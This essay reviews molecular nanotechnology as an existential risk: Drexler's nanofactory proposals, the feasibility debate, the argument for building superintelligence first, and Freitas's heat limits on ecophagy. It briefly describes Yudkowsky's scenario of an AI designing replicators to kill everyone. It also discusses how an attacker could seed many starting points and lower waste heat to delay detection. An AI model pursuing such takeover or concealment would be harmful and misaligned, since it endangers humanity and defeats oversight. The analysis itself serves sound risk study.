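# Destructive molecular nanotechnology as an existential risk: defence, superintelligence and delay

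## What is the argument about nanotechnology, superintelligence and delay?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making objects with very small machines that would bond molecules together at chosen positions, so that every atom is where the designer wanted it. It is also called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. Nobody has built such machines, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could. Since 1986, a number of writers have treated the technology as a possible cause of human extinction. Some of them recommend that humanity build an intelligence greater than its own before it masters molecular nanotechnology, because they think people alone could not develop a defence in time. Others would rather slow or give up nanotechnology, and they disagree with their critics about whether delay would make the world safer or more dangerous.

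### The technology

The proposal comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who divided technology into two styles in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Bulk technology, from chipped flint to silicon chips, moves atoms in huge numbers, and even a transistor of the 1980s contained trillions of them. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules individually. Drexler cited the living cell as evidence that this is possible in some form. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, works along a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies, so it is a programmable machine for building complex molecules. Drexler expected engineers to begin by designing proteins, then use them as motors, bearings and moving parts to build robot arms small enough to handle single molecules. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes the idea more simply as an automated factory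 with conveyor belts and swinging arms, a million times smaller than a real one and working a million times faster.

The literature uses three main terms for these machines. An assembler is a molecular-scale device that builds structures by guiding chemical reactions to chosen places. It needs a design, suitable chemicals and energy. A replicator is a machine that can build copies of itself from the materials and energy around it. An assembler would count as a replicator only if it could find its own supplies, in soil or leaves for instance, and turn them into a second assembler. A nanofactory is a fixed machine, the size of a desktop appliance or larger, that makes atomically precise products and need not be able to copy itself in the wild.

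Drexler's later work centres on the nanofactory. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short investigation by a grant-making organisation that interviewed him, says he envisages arrays of tiny devices, with gearboxes and motors, that bring reactive molecules together in a controlled sequence. The raw materials would be compounds of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and a data file would define the product, as in 3D printing. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler estimated that such a system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours), and that production systems could double their own capital stock in the same time. One nanofactory could therefore make another, and their number could grow very quickly, but only for as long as somebody supplied them. The danger would come from what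 a nanofactory's owner chose to make with it, rather than from its own growth, as with a replicator loose in the environment.

Little of this applies to most of what people now sell or study as nanotechnology. The United States' National Nanotechnology Initiative defines the field as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). That definition includes coatings, carbon nanotubes and microscopes that can move single atoms, none of which amounts to programmable manufacture of large objects. Their hazards are more familiar. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, an essay in the journal The New Atlantis, describes a broad consensus that the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment should be investigated, with a view to possible regulation. A particle that causes cancer is a serious hazard, but it does not multiply,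 and regulators can treat it much like other toxic substances. Open Philanthropy knew of arguments that molecular nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, but knew of no such arguments about the rest of the field.

### Where the worry began

Drexler proposed the technology and warned of it in the same book, where he wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, brought the warning to readers of Wired magazine. His article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000), argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics share the dangerous property of self-replication and could enable individuals to cause mass destruction. In the same month the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas published the first attempt at a quantitative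 analysis, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000). It gave the scenario its technical name, ecophagy, meaning the consumption of the biosphere by replicators that turn living matter into copies of themselves. Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) ranked ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first.

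Bostrom's paper also supplied the vocabulary for most of the later discussion. He defined an existential risk as a threat that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible, but it falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom uses "risk" in a subjective sense, relative to what people know at the time, so molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has built, can be an existential risk even if it later turns out to be impossible. His example is the first atomic bomb test, before which some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later physics showed that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it had some reason to fear that outcome.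 This standard is easy to meet, and meeting it does not show how much attention a risk deserves. Bostrom's ranking does not settle that either, because he ordered the risks roughly by his own estimate of their probability and offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than as a firm claim.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) expected superintelligence to bring explosive progress across science and technology because it would do the research itself, with superhuman efficiency. If it speeds up all research, it will also speed up research on defences against nanotechnology.

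### The argument, step by step

Different writers contributed different parts of the case, and few of them endorsed all of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The machines can be built. This has to mean machines capable enough to be dangerous, and Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus that they are feasible even in principle.

2. They could cause an existential catastrophe. Ecophagy, which most people know as "grey goo", is the famous scenario. War is another, since nanofactories might turn out new weapons cheaply and in great numbers.

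3. Attack is easier than defence. The usual name for this comparison is the offence-defence balance. Bostrom thought a destructive replicator considerably easier to develop than an active shield, which is Drexler's term for an automated defence, in place beforehand, that would detect and destroy dangerous replicators or weapons. If Bostrom is right, there will be a period of vulnerability between the first ability to build the weapon and the deployment of an adequate defence.

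4. Human designers could not close this gap in time, but a superintelligence could.

5. Slowing nanotechnology does not remove the danger. Some country or laboratory may carry on in spite of a ban, and with a weapon that replicates itself a single breach could be enough.

6. Superintelligence should therefore come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, reached this conclusion by counting. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Active shields*, a mailing-list post, reasoned that if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has two risks to survive, because even a successful active shield cannot build a benevolent superintelligence. If greater-than-human intelligence comes first, there is only one.

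### How the steps depend on one another

The first three steps are linked, because if nobody can build the machines, they cannot destroy anything, and it does not matter whether attack beats defence. But all three steps have to concern the same machine. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he regards his analysis of the nanofactory as less uncertain than his analysis of the small mobile assemblers in his 1986 book, and Open Philanthropy was itself highly uncertain whether anyone could make replicators able to consume the Earth's resources. Somebody who finds the nanofactory plausible therefore has a reason to worry about cheap weapons, but not yet about ecophagy. The balance between attack and defence may also differ between these cases, since a shield against replicators would differ from a defence against an army.

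Step 4 does not follow from step 3. We can infer from attack being easier than defence that there will be a dangerous interval, but not how long it will last or whether people could get through it by other means. Bostrom himself described such means. He imagined a leading laboratory that has just built a general assembler, with designs for dangerous replicators already on the internet and rival laboratories not far behind. He proposed that, until reliable countermeasures were in place, states should restrict the uses of assemblers, monitor one another closely and, if persuasion failed, use force against a state that refused. This policy would be frightening and hard to carry out, but it would not require a superintelligence.

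Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would make progress in nanotechnology much faster and so shorten the period of vulnerability, but he did not claim that only a superintelligence could build the defence. In another post, Yudkowsky argued that the intercontinental missile had already allowed attack to overpower defence, that nanotechnology would worsen the imbalance and remove whatever has so far prevented nuclear war, and that humanity would not survive if nanotechnology arrived before AI. If superintelligence merely shortens the dangerous period, its early arrival is one advantage to weigh against its disadvantages, but if nothing else can bring humanity through, it becomes close to a necessity. Step 4, as stated above, is the stronger claim and needs its own argument about the limits of human engineers.

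The claim about delay, step 5, does not depend on any of this. It concerns enforcement and competition between states and companies, and it could be true even if defence were easy. It is only the claim that slowing nanotechnology would not remove the danger, which leaves open that slowing it would reduce the danger. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle made a much stronger claim in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They held that attempts to block the research would fail and would make the world more dangerous, mainly by holding back the responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences. Bostrom doubted that any ban could be fully effective, but he still wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach he called differential technological development. On his view, delay is useful when it gives the defence time to arrive first.

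Someone could accept the first five steps but not the sixth, and prefer to wait, because superintelligence has dangers of its own. A badly programmed superintelligence is fourth in Bostrom's list of sudden extinctions, three places below the danger that superintelligence is supposed to relieve. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that humanity must run the risk from superintelligence sooner or later and that running it early does not make it much worse. Bostrom stated the first half, writing that these are dangers "we will have to face at some point no matter what". The second half is harder to defend, since a project in a hurry may take less care. The conclusion has other supporters nonetheless. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds similar arguments in the inventor Ray Kurzweil and in the AI researcher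 Ben Goertzel, who proposed an "AGI Nanny", a system that would steward humanity through the development of dangerous technologies.

One can accept that the machines are feasible, that they could be catastrophic and that attack is easier than defence, without concluding that defence requires superintelligence. Joy came close to this position. He thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones, but he did not want superintelligent machines built as a remedy, since intelligent robots were among the things he feared. Hughes (2007) recounts in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy instead proposed relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop such technologies. Freitas and Merkle rejected that proposal, but they did not turn to superintelligence for defence either. They thought effective countermeasures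 against self-replicating systems should be feasible, though only with significant effort, and Freitas's calculations had suggested that vigilant monitoring could catch an outbreak early enough for a defence to work.

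## Can the machines that the argument assumes be built?

The argument's first step is that somebody could build the machines. Writers on both sides tend to merge three questions about it: whether the machines are physically possible, whether they are too difficult for people to build this century, and, if so, whether advanced AI could shorten the work or would depend on the same slow experiments.

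### What Drexler proposed

Critics often treat Drexler's two main books as one, although their claims differ. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he meant *Engines of Creation* (1986) as an estimate of the outer limit of future manufacturing, after many generations of machines had each built better ones. In *Nanosystems* he applied a stricter standard of proof and considered fewer raw materials and products. Some critics took the "universal assembler", a heading in *Engines of Creation*, to mean a machine that could make any object, but Drexler wrote in the same book that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist.

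*Nanosystems* describes mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically guiding molecules into contact. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random, and the chemist chooses conditions in which enough of the collisions give the desired product. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would hold one reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece. It would have to position the molecule to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of the bond between two carbon atoms.

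The tool then has to release the material it carries. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes one of Drexler's examples, in which a tool carries reactive carbon to the workpiece, where the carbon bonds. The tool twists by 90 degrees to break one part of the double bond between tool and carbon, then pulls away to break the rest.

A useful machine would have to repeat steps like this millions of times with hardly a mistake. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's review of American nanotechnology research, carried out at Congress's request, explains that if each joining step has a small chance of going wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the product is roughly the sum of those chances. As products become more complex, a process that cannot correct its errors will eventually yield almost nothing that works.

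Drexler's smallest design gives an idea of how reliable the machines would need to be. Freitas and Merkle describe it in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* as a sealed box about 100 nanometres across, with around 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. At about 200 operations per second, it could build an object as complex as itself in roughly a day, using some 17 million operations. Drexler allowed one error per 100 million operations, and at that rate about five in six copies would have no errors. For mature systems he expected one error in 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Even then a one-kilogram object would contain errors, because a kilogram of carbon has about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms. Drexler therefore relied on designs with enough redundancy to keep working when some parts fail.

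Speed is the other difficulty. A single device that placed a million atoms per second would need more than a trillion years to make a kilogram of carbon. Drexler's figure of under 10,000 seconds would therefore require about five million billion devices working at once. The smallest would join molecules into tiny blocks, and larger machines would fit the blocks together. Drexler calculated that if parts one nanometre apart moved past a device at 10 centimetres per second, the device could perform 100 million reactions per second, and he lowered this to one million to be cautious. He told Open Philanthropy that at the lower rate, a nanofactory about a metre in size could make the parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

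Even the small assembler differs from the replicator in the ecophagy scenario, because it would float in a liquid full of specially prepared molecules and receive both its power and its instructions as pulses of sound from outside. Freitas and Merkle also point out that Drexler gave no method for separating a new assembler from its parent without disturbing the parent's interior.

### Is it physically possible?

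The best-known attack on the proposal came from Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, closed cages of carbon atoms. In 2001 he made two objections, which he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. He argued that a machine must control several atoms at once to steer a chemical reaction, and would need a finger for each. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the available space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off in the right place.

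Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would move whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbours, and enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers. Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and computer-controlled arms would bring the molecules together, and precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping apart molecules that should not react. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

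The two slogans have not held up well. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who is himself sceptical about molecular manufacturing, said in an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley had "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis". Smalley's last point is stronger because it does not depend on fingers. Every product needs a sequence of reactions that work, and if there are few such reactions, a nanofactory can make few things. Moriarty has a similar worry. He thinks Drexler chose his materials carefully but cannot see why the method should extend to nearly all others. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he called the technology probably feasible in principle for "a relatively narrow subset of materials". A nanofactory limited in this way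 could not make every product of modern industry, but it might still make weapons, since a dangerous machine might need only a few materials.

Richard Jones, then a physicist at the University of Sheffield, objected to the engineering rather than the chemistry. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he considered a submarine small enough to travel through a blood vessel. The liquid's viscosity would affect it far more than its own momentum. Molecules of the liquid would constantly bombard it (Brownian motion), jostling it and making its internal parts bend and flex. Surface forces, which are very strong at this scale, would probably make it stick to the first thing it touched. Living cells use these conditions. Their proteins change shape and their parts find one another through random motion. Jones thought that designers should copy this approach, and that rigid gears and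 bearings were the least likely way to succeed.

Part of the reply is that Drexler's nanofactory would have stiff parts in a dry, sealed interior. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the technology's consequences, also argued that rigid machinery would have advantages, including surfaces that slide with very little friction. Jones accepted in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, that the difficulties would be worst at ordinary temperatures and pressures, and less serious in a hard vacuum at very low temperatures. Designers can choose the conditions inside a factory, but a free-living replicator would have to work in soil, water and air, so Jones's objection is much stronger against ecophagy than against cheap weapons from a nanofactory.

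Jones found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and did not think the proposals broke any physical law. But he complained that many vital components remained "black boxes", whose function Drexler had described without working out how they would perform it. The National Research Council's committee reached a similar position in 2006. It considered the very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency that a nanofactory would need, and identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But according to Open Philanthropy, the committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems would eventually perform, or how fast and how accurately. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the committee's request for experimental demonstrations that would supply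 "ground truth for abstract models".

Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, when it reported seeing no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy gave this report little weight because it covered the subject in only two pages and seemed to be about the small mobile assemblers proposed in 1986. Open Philanthropy's own inquiry was also modest, resting mainly on conversations with five people. One of them was Drexler, with whom the inquiry's author had previously worked. The five generally found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle, but it was unclear which of the promised capabilities they had in mind.

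There is fairly good reason to think the proposed machines are physically possible, but only in a weak sense. Living cells already build with molecular machines, and no known physical law rules out a mechanical version made of harder materials. But nobody has shown that such a version could reach the speed and accuracy described in *Nanosystems*, and the argument for danger depends on roughly that performance.

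### What experimenters have achieved

Experimenters have arranged single atoms since 1990, when researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with them. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a very sharp tip so close to a surface that it can detect individual atoms and sometimes move them. Most later work of this kind also consisted of pushing, pulling or sliding atoms about. The National Research Council noted that many of the resulting structures were weakly bonded and stable only at extremely low temperatures.

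Silicon has given better results. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and removed chosen ones with a current from the microscope's tip. Chemical reactions can then happen only in the gaps, and the pattern survives at room temperature. In 2004 scientists associated with an Australian quantum computing project used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes later work in which researchers made wires and logic gates on hydrogen-covered silicon.

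None of this was yet mechanosynthesis as Drexler had described it. In a comment on Jones's blog in the mid-2000s, Moriarty observed that no one had demonstrated any of the steps in *Nanosystems*. He then obtained funding to try. His group started with diamond, the material that Freitas and Merkle favoured, but after ten months it had little more than a few blurred images of the surface. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the group had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. On silicon, the group could repair the tip by pressing it gently into the sample, but diamond is too hard for that. The group moved to silicon and made a mechanically operated switch a few atoms in size.

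Theorists had meanwhile run into a version of the sticky-finger problem. Researchers working with Freitas and Merkle simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond and then withdraw. The pair bonded easily to the surface, but the system had less energy if the pair came away again with the tool. In the first simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five. In a later simulation, the same tool placed the pair reliably.

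Experiments on silicon have now gone further. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, presented a technique that reverses the usual arrangement. Specially synthesised tool molecules sit on a flat surface, and the workpiece takes the place of the microscope's tip. Kirby (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on hydrogen-covered silicon and then bonding a further pair on top. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports using the same technique to both add and remove atoms. The operators lined up the tool sideways, then moved it up and down, and produced previously unreported arrangements of carbon and silicon.

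These results answer Moriarty's complaint that nobody had shown a single step. They also count against Smalley's claim that simple mechanical motion could not make precise chemistry happen as desired, because here it did so without an enzyme. They are much weaker evidence against his prediction of a short list, because the reactions so far involve only a few kinds of atom. Other laboratories still need to repeat the results. The work is also still very far from a nanofactory, since the new structures grow by two atoms at a time and Drexler's smallest assembler has 20 million.

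Work with DNA has the opposite strengths, producing many copies but with less precision. In DNA origami, a strand about 7,000 units long folds itself into a shape that the designer has encoded in its sequence. Shvydun and colleagues put the output of one small synthesis at about 10<sup>12</sup> copies. A typical flat piece has about 200 attachment points in an area of 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, so the points are six or seven nanometres apart. Protein machines are less developed as construction tools, although the National Research Council described a natural molecular motor that researchers had re-engineered to stop when they added zinc and restart when they removed it. Moriarty said in 2014 that scientists had very little idea how to get from self-assembled structures of 20 nanometres to structures of a millimetre.

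### Could people build a nanofactory this century?

Advocates have a poor record of forecasting. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. In the mid-2000s the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought a working fabricator was plausible within ten years, perhaps sooner, which Jones rightly called highly implausible. Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have nanofactories on the market by 2030 and is far behind schedule. Drexler was more careful. In 2015 he told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect a nanofactory within ten years, but that a well-organised effort might achieve one in that time.

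The sceptics gave longer estimates. Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that, on an optimistic view, scientists might be able to build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, or around 2044, by a method that could not be scaled up. He thought anything more advanced was extremely unlikely before then. The carbon structures of 2026 are an early start on that task, so he may have been somewhat too pessimistic about the first stage. The National Research Council calculated that the chip industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, or around 2046, if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years. Reaching those dimensions would be easier than building a nanofactory.

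How much we should infer from the slow progress depends on its cause. Drexler thinks nobody has organised a serious effort because people don't agree on whether the goal is feasible or how to reach it. Jones thinks the science is simply hard. Funding patterns give Drexler's explanation some support. The American government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2015, but Open Philanthropy found no focused programme on atomically precise manufacturing anywhere. In 2013, two small non-profit organisations, the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, had revenues of $814,135 and $2,194 respectively. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly.

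That situation has changed at least a little. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, now works on atomically precise fabrication, and the paper by Barrera and colleagues lists sixty authors from the company, including Freitas and Merkle. Drexler's account of the delay will look more plausible if a team of this size moves quickly from pairs of atoms to larger structures, and Jones's will if the team gets stuck.

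Researchers also disagree about the route. Freitas and Merkle want to go directly to hard materials. Drexler would begin with a "soft" device made of biological molecules, a sort of 3D printer that works in liquid and is accurate to about a nanometre, and use it to build stiffer and more precise successors. Jones agrees with him about where to begin, and in Open Philanthropy (2014) he was more optimistic about soft methods such as DNA nanotechnology than about hard ones. But he could not see how to get from soft machines to hard ones. Drexler proposes a gradual transition. Engineers would first introduce mechanical transport inside the liquid, while still relying on random motion to turn each molecule the right way round, and then reduce the liquid as the machinery took over its functions. He has not written extensively about this transition, which remains one of the weakest parts of his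 plan.

None of this justifies much confidence about 2100, which is twice as far in the future as the IBM experiment is in the past. A nanofactory by then seems possible, but I can find no published pathway complete enough to make me expect one.

 

There would probably be some warning. Nearly everyone Open Philanthropy consulted thought the technology was very unlikely to surprise a close observer of the field, unless a government developed it in secret.

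### Would advanced AI shorten the work?

Yudkowsky has described an AI that designs "diamondoid bacteria", tiny replicators that run on sunlight and common elements from the air, and uses them to kill everyone. In 2023 a computational physicist objected that no scientific literature on them exists. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small, cage-shaped hydrocarbons, and research on building with them had largely stopped after the failure at Nottingham. The physicist guessed that, at the current rate, nanofactories of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away, if possible at all.

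Yudkowsky's case does not depend on diamond. He thinks designers could use strong covalent bonds where proteins rely on weaker forces to hold their shape, and that the resulting machines would surpass bacteria as aeroplanes surpass birds. The critic replied that weak forces are often an advantage, because a machine that assembles things must release them as well as grip them.

Other defenders said that the critic had judged the problem by the progress of human researchers, which might matter little if a million superintelligent systems were working on it. One defender put the chance that such a workforce would produce a powerful nanofactory of some kind at about 50%, but admitted that the number was a wild guess. The two sides were closer on what is physically possible. Both thought it at least 95% likely that some self-replicating machine more impressive than a bacterium could exist, if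 its designers could use any material.

The defenders and the critic disagreed mainly about experiments. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for systems of this size, so scientists use approximations, and a good simulation can take a supercomputer days or weeks. Scientists must then check the result in a laboratory, which means ordering parts, preparing samples and working out why earlier attempts failed. The defenders expected AI systems to direct large numbers of human technicians, or to build automated laboratories within a year or two. The critic thought building the laboratories alone could take longer than that.

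Protein science offers some evidence for each side. AI programs can now predict the shapes of proteins and help design new ones, and three scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on these problems. Such programs should help with Drexler's soft route, which begins with designed proteins. But the programs that predict shapes learned from a large archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Mechanosynthesis has no such archive, since experimenters have demonstrated only a handful of reactions.

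AI could help to build these machines. Moriarty has suggested that machine learning could prepare microscope tips and position atoms, both of which now take great patience, and he hoped that by 2040 a scientist might simply tell a computer which nanostructure to build. Such automation would speed up experiments, while better reasoning would mostly reduce the number that researchers need. Nobody knows how many they will need. If a few thousand well-chosen experiments are enough, advanced AI might compress decades of work into a few years. If most new designs fail for reasons that no simulation predicted, as the work on diamond did, the AI would spend much of its time waiting for results.

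## How could molecular nanotechnology cause an existential catastrophe?

Writers on the subject describe two ways molecular nanotechnology could destroy civilisation: ecophagy, and a war fought with factory-made weapons that would not need to replicate. Ecophagy requires a machine that is much harder to build than a nanofactory, and probably somebody who wants to destroy everything, whereas war requires only the nanofactory and the usual motives of rival states. But a war might well leave survivors.

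### Why replicators could not keep doubling

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to copy itself. If each copy also replicated, the number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds, and one machine would become about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings.

Freitas estimated that the smallest replicator able to live off the biosphere would weigh about 1.7 × 10<sup>-18</sup> kilograms, so those 69 billion machines would together weigh about a tenth of a milligram, roughly as much as a grain of sand. At the same rate, the machines would outweigh the Earth after about 40 hours, but Drexler himself pointed out that the raw materials would run out long before then. A population can keep doubling only while its members can find material and energy, reach new supplies and get rid of their waste heat. Freitas tried to quantify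 each of these limits.

Living matter would be the main target because it supplies both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock has very little of either. Freitas put the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms. About 23% of that is carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of replicators made mostly of carbon. If the replicators copied themselves every 100 seconds without other limits, the descendants of a single machine could reach that total in a little over two hours.

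But they would need other elements too. The nanomachine designs that existed in 2000 contained about 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, while living matter contains about 0.2%. Replicators with that composition might take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves, because they would have to collect enough sulphur. This is a fairly weak limit, since a designer might choose a different composition, as Freitas acknowledged for several other scarce elements.

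Replicators would also have to spread. Freitas assumed they would drift at about 10 metres per second, roughly the average wind speed. At that speed, they would need almost a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. The time falls with the square root of the number of evenly spaced starting points, so 10,000 of them would reduce it to about six hours. Distance therefore gives much more protection against an accident, which would probably begin in one place, than against an attacker, who could choose many.

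Freitas calculated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace plant regrowth, so a very slow ecophagy might never finish.

### The heat limit

Freitas thought waste heat would restrict replicators more than any of this. Taking molecules apart and building new ones releases heat. He used Drexler's estimate that machines designed without efficiency as a priority would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of finished product, about as much as burning five kilograms of wood. If too many replicators worked at once, they would heat the Earth's surface until water boiled and their food caught fire.

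The last doubling matters most, because it produces as many machines as all the earlier ones together. Freitas calculated the shortest time it could take without pushing the average surface temperature above a chosen value, T:

t = E / (4πR<sup>2</sup>εσT<sup>4</sup> − S)

Here E is the heat that the last doubling releases, and S is the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight. The other term in the brackets is the rate at which the Earth loses heat to space at temperature T, which depends on the Earth's radius (R), how well its surface radiates (ε) and a physical constant (σ). The difference between this heat loss and S is the rate at which replicators could add heat without passing the limit. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, the Earth would radiate about 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts and absorb about 1.75 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts from the Sun, so replicators could add about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts.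 Freitas put E at about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules, so the last doubling would take about 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or four months.

The answer changes greatly with the efficiency of the machines. These are Freitas's minimum times for the last doubling, rounded:

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
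| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas's best-known estimate, the 20 months at the top of the table, covers only the last doubling. His simplified model leaves out the greenhouse effect and starts at 281 kelvin, so 285 kelvin represents 4°C of warming. He took that to be close to the smallest change that climate monitoring would detect at once.

Freitas also gave a figure of seven months, which covers the last 17 doublings and allows the temperature to reach 300 kelvin. A population that copied itself every 100 seconds would reach the heat limit after about two hours, when it weighed 0.001% as much as all living things. From then on, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, so together they would take about twice as long as the last doubling alone. Freitas concluded that ecophagy slow enough to stay cool would give months of warning, and that any faster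 ecophagy could be detected by its heat.

### How much warning would there be?

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a post to a mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) welcomed the numbers but doubted the conclusion. The 20-month estimate makes sense only if the replicators' designer hopes to finish before anyone notices. Finney found this absurd, because people would notice the loss of New York even if temperature readings didn't reveal the replicators. He thought the seven-month scenario more plausible.

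However, both figures assume wasteful machines. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would try to reduce waste heat, and plants already use only about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Finney calculated that at 10 MJ per kilogram the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. He also mentioned an extreme case of 76 seconds, but this deserves little weight because it comes from a part of Freitas's paper that ignores heat, and it requires replicators to copy themselves every second, which Freitas thought probably unachievable. Even at Drexler's theoretical minimum of 0.1 MJ per kilogram, for which nobody has a design, the last doubling alone would take about 17 minutes at the boiling point of water.

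Freitas also appears to overstate the heat, which Finney did not point out. The 100 MJ is the heat released for each kilogram of finished replicator, but Freitas multiplied it by the mass of all living things, although by his own account less than a quarter of that mass could become replicators. Building 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of them would release about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. The heat-limited phase would then take about a month at 300 kelvin, or a little under five months at 285. Finney's more efficient machines would need about three days at 300 kelvin. Some of Freitas's simplifications err in the other direction. A realistic value for how well the Earth's surface radiates heat would lengthen his times by about 40%, and greenhouse gases would make the warming easier to see.

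Freitas also considered replicators that would multiply outside living matter. On bare rock, they would depend on sunlight and need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of life on land. In the air, they could multiply much faster. They might dim the Sun by 1%, which instruments could detect, only three and a half hours before they blocked sunlight completely. Freitas suggested that sensitive dust monitors could find them earlier. Without such monitors already in place, though, this scenario hardly fits his general claim that vigilant observers would have time to respond.

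Finney also complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as comparatively easy. One defence Freitas described would use machines to inspect every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought replicators could have "wiped out the world ten times over" before anyone built such a system. He also noted that Freitas had matched this very advanced defence against attackers less efficient than green plants.

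Drexler warned in 1986 that replicators could reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Freitas showed that wasteful replicators could not do this, but he did not show that all replicators would be wasteful. The amount of warning depends mainly on how efficient the replicators are, which nobody can yet estimate, and could range from a few days to months.

### Why malice came to seem more dangerous than accident

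Drexler wrote in 1986 that humanity "cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that industry would have no reason to build machines capable of such an accident, because manufacturers could do the same work more simply and efficiently with systems that do not replicate themselves. Drexler (2004) summarised the argument for a general audience in *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

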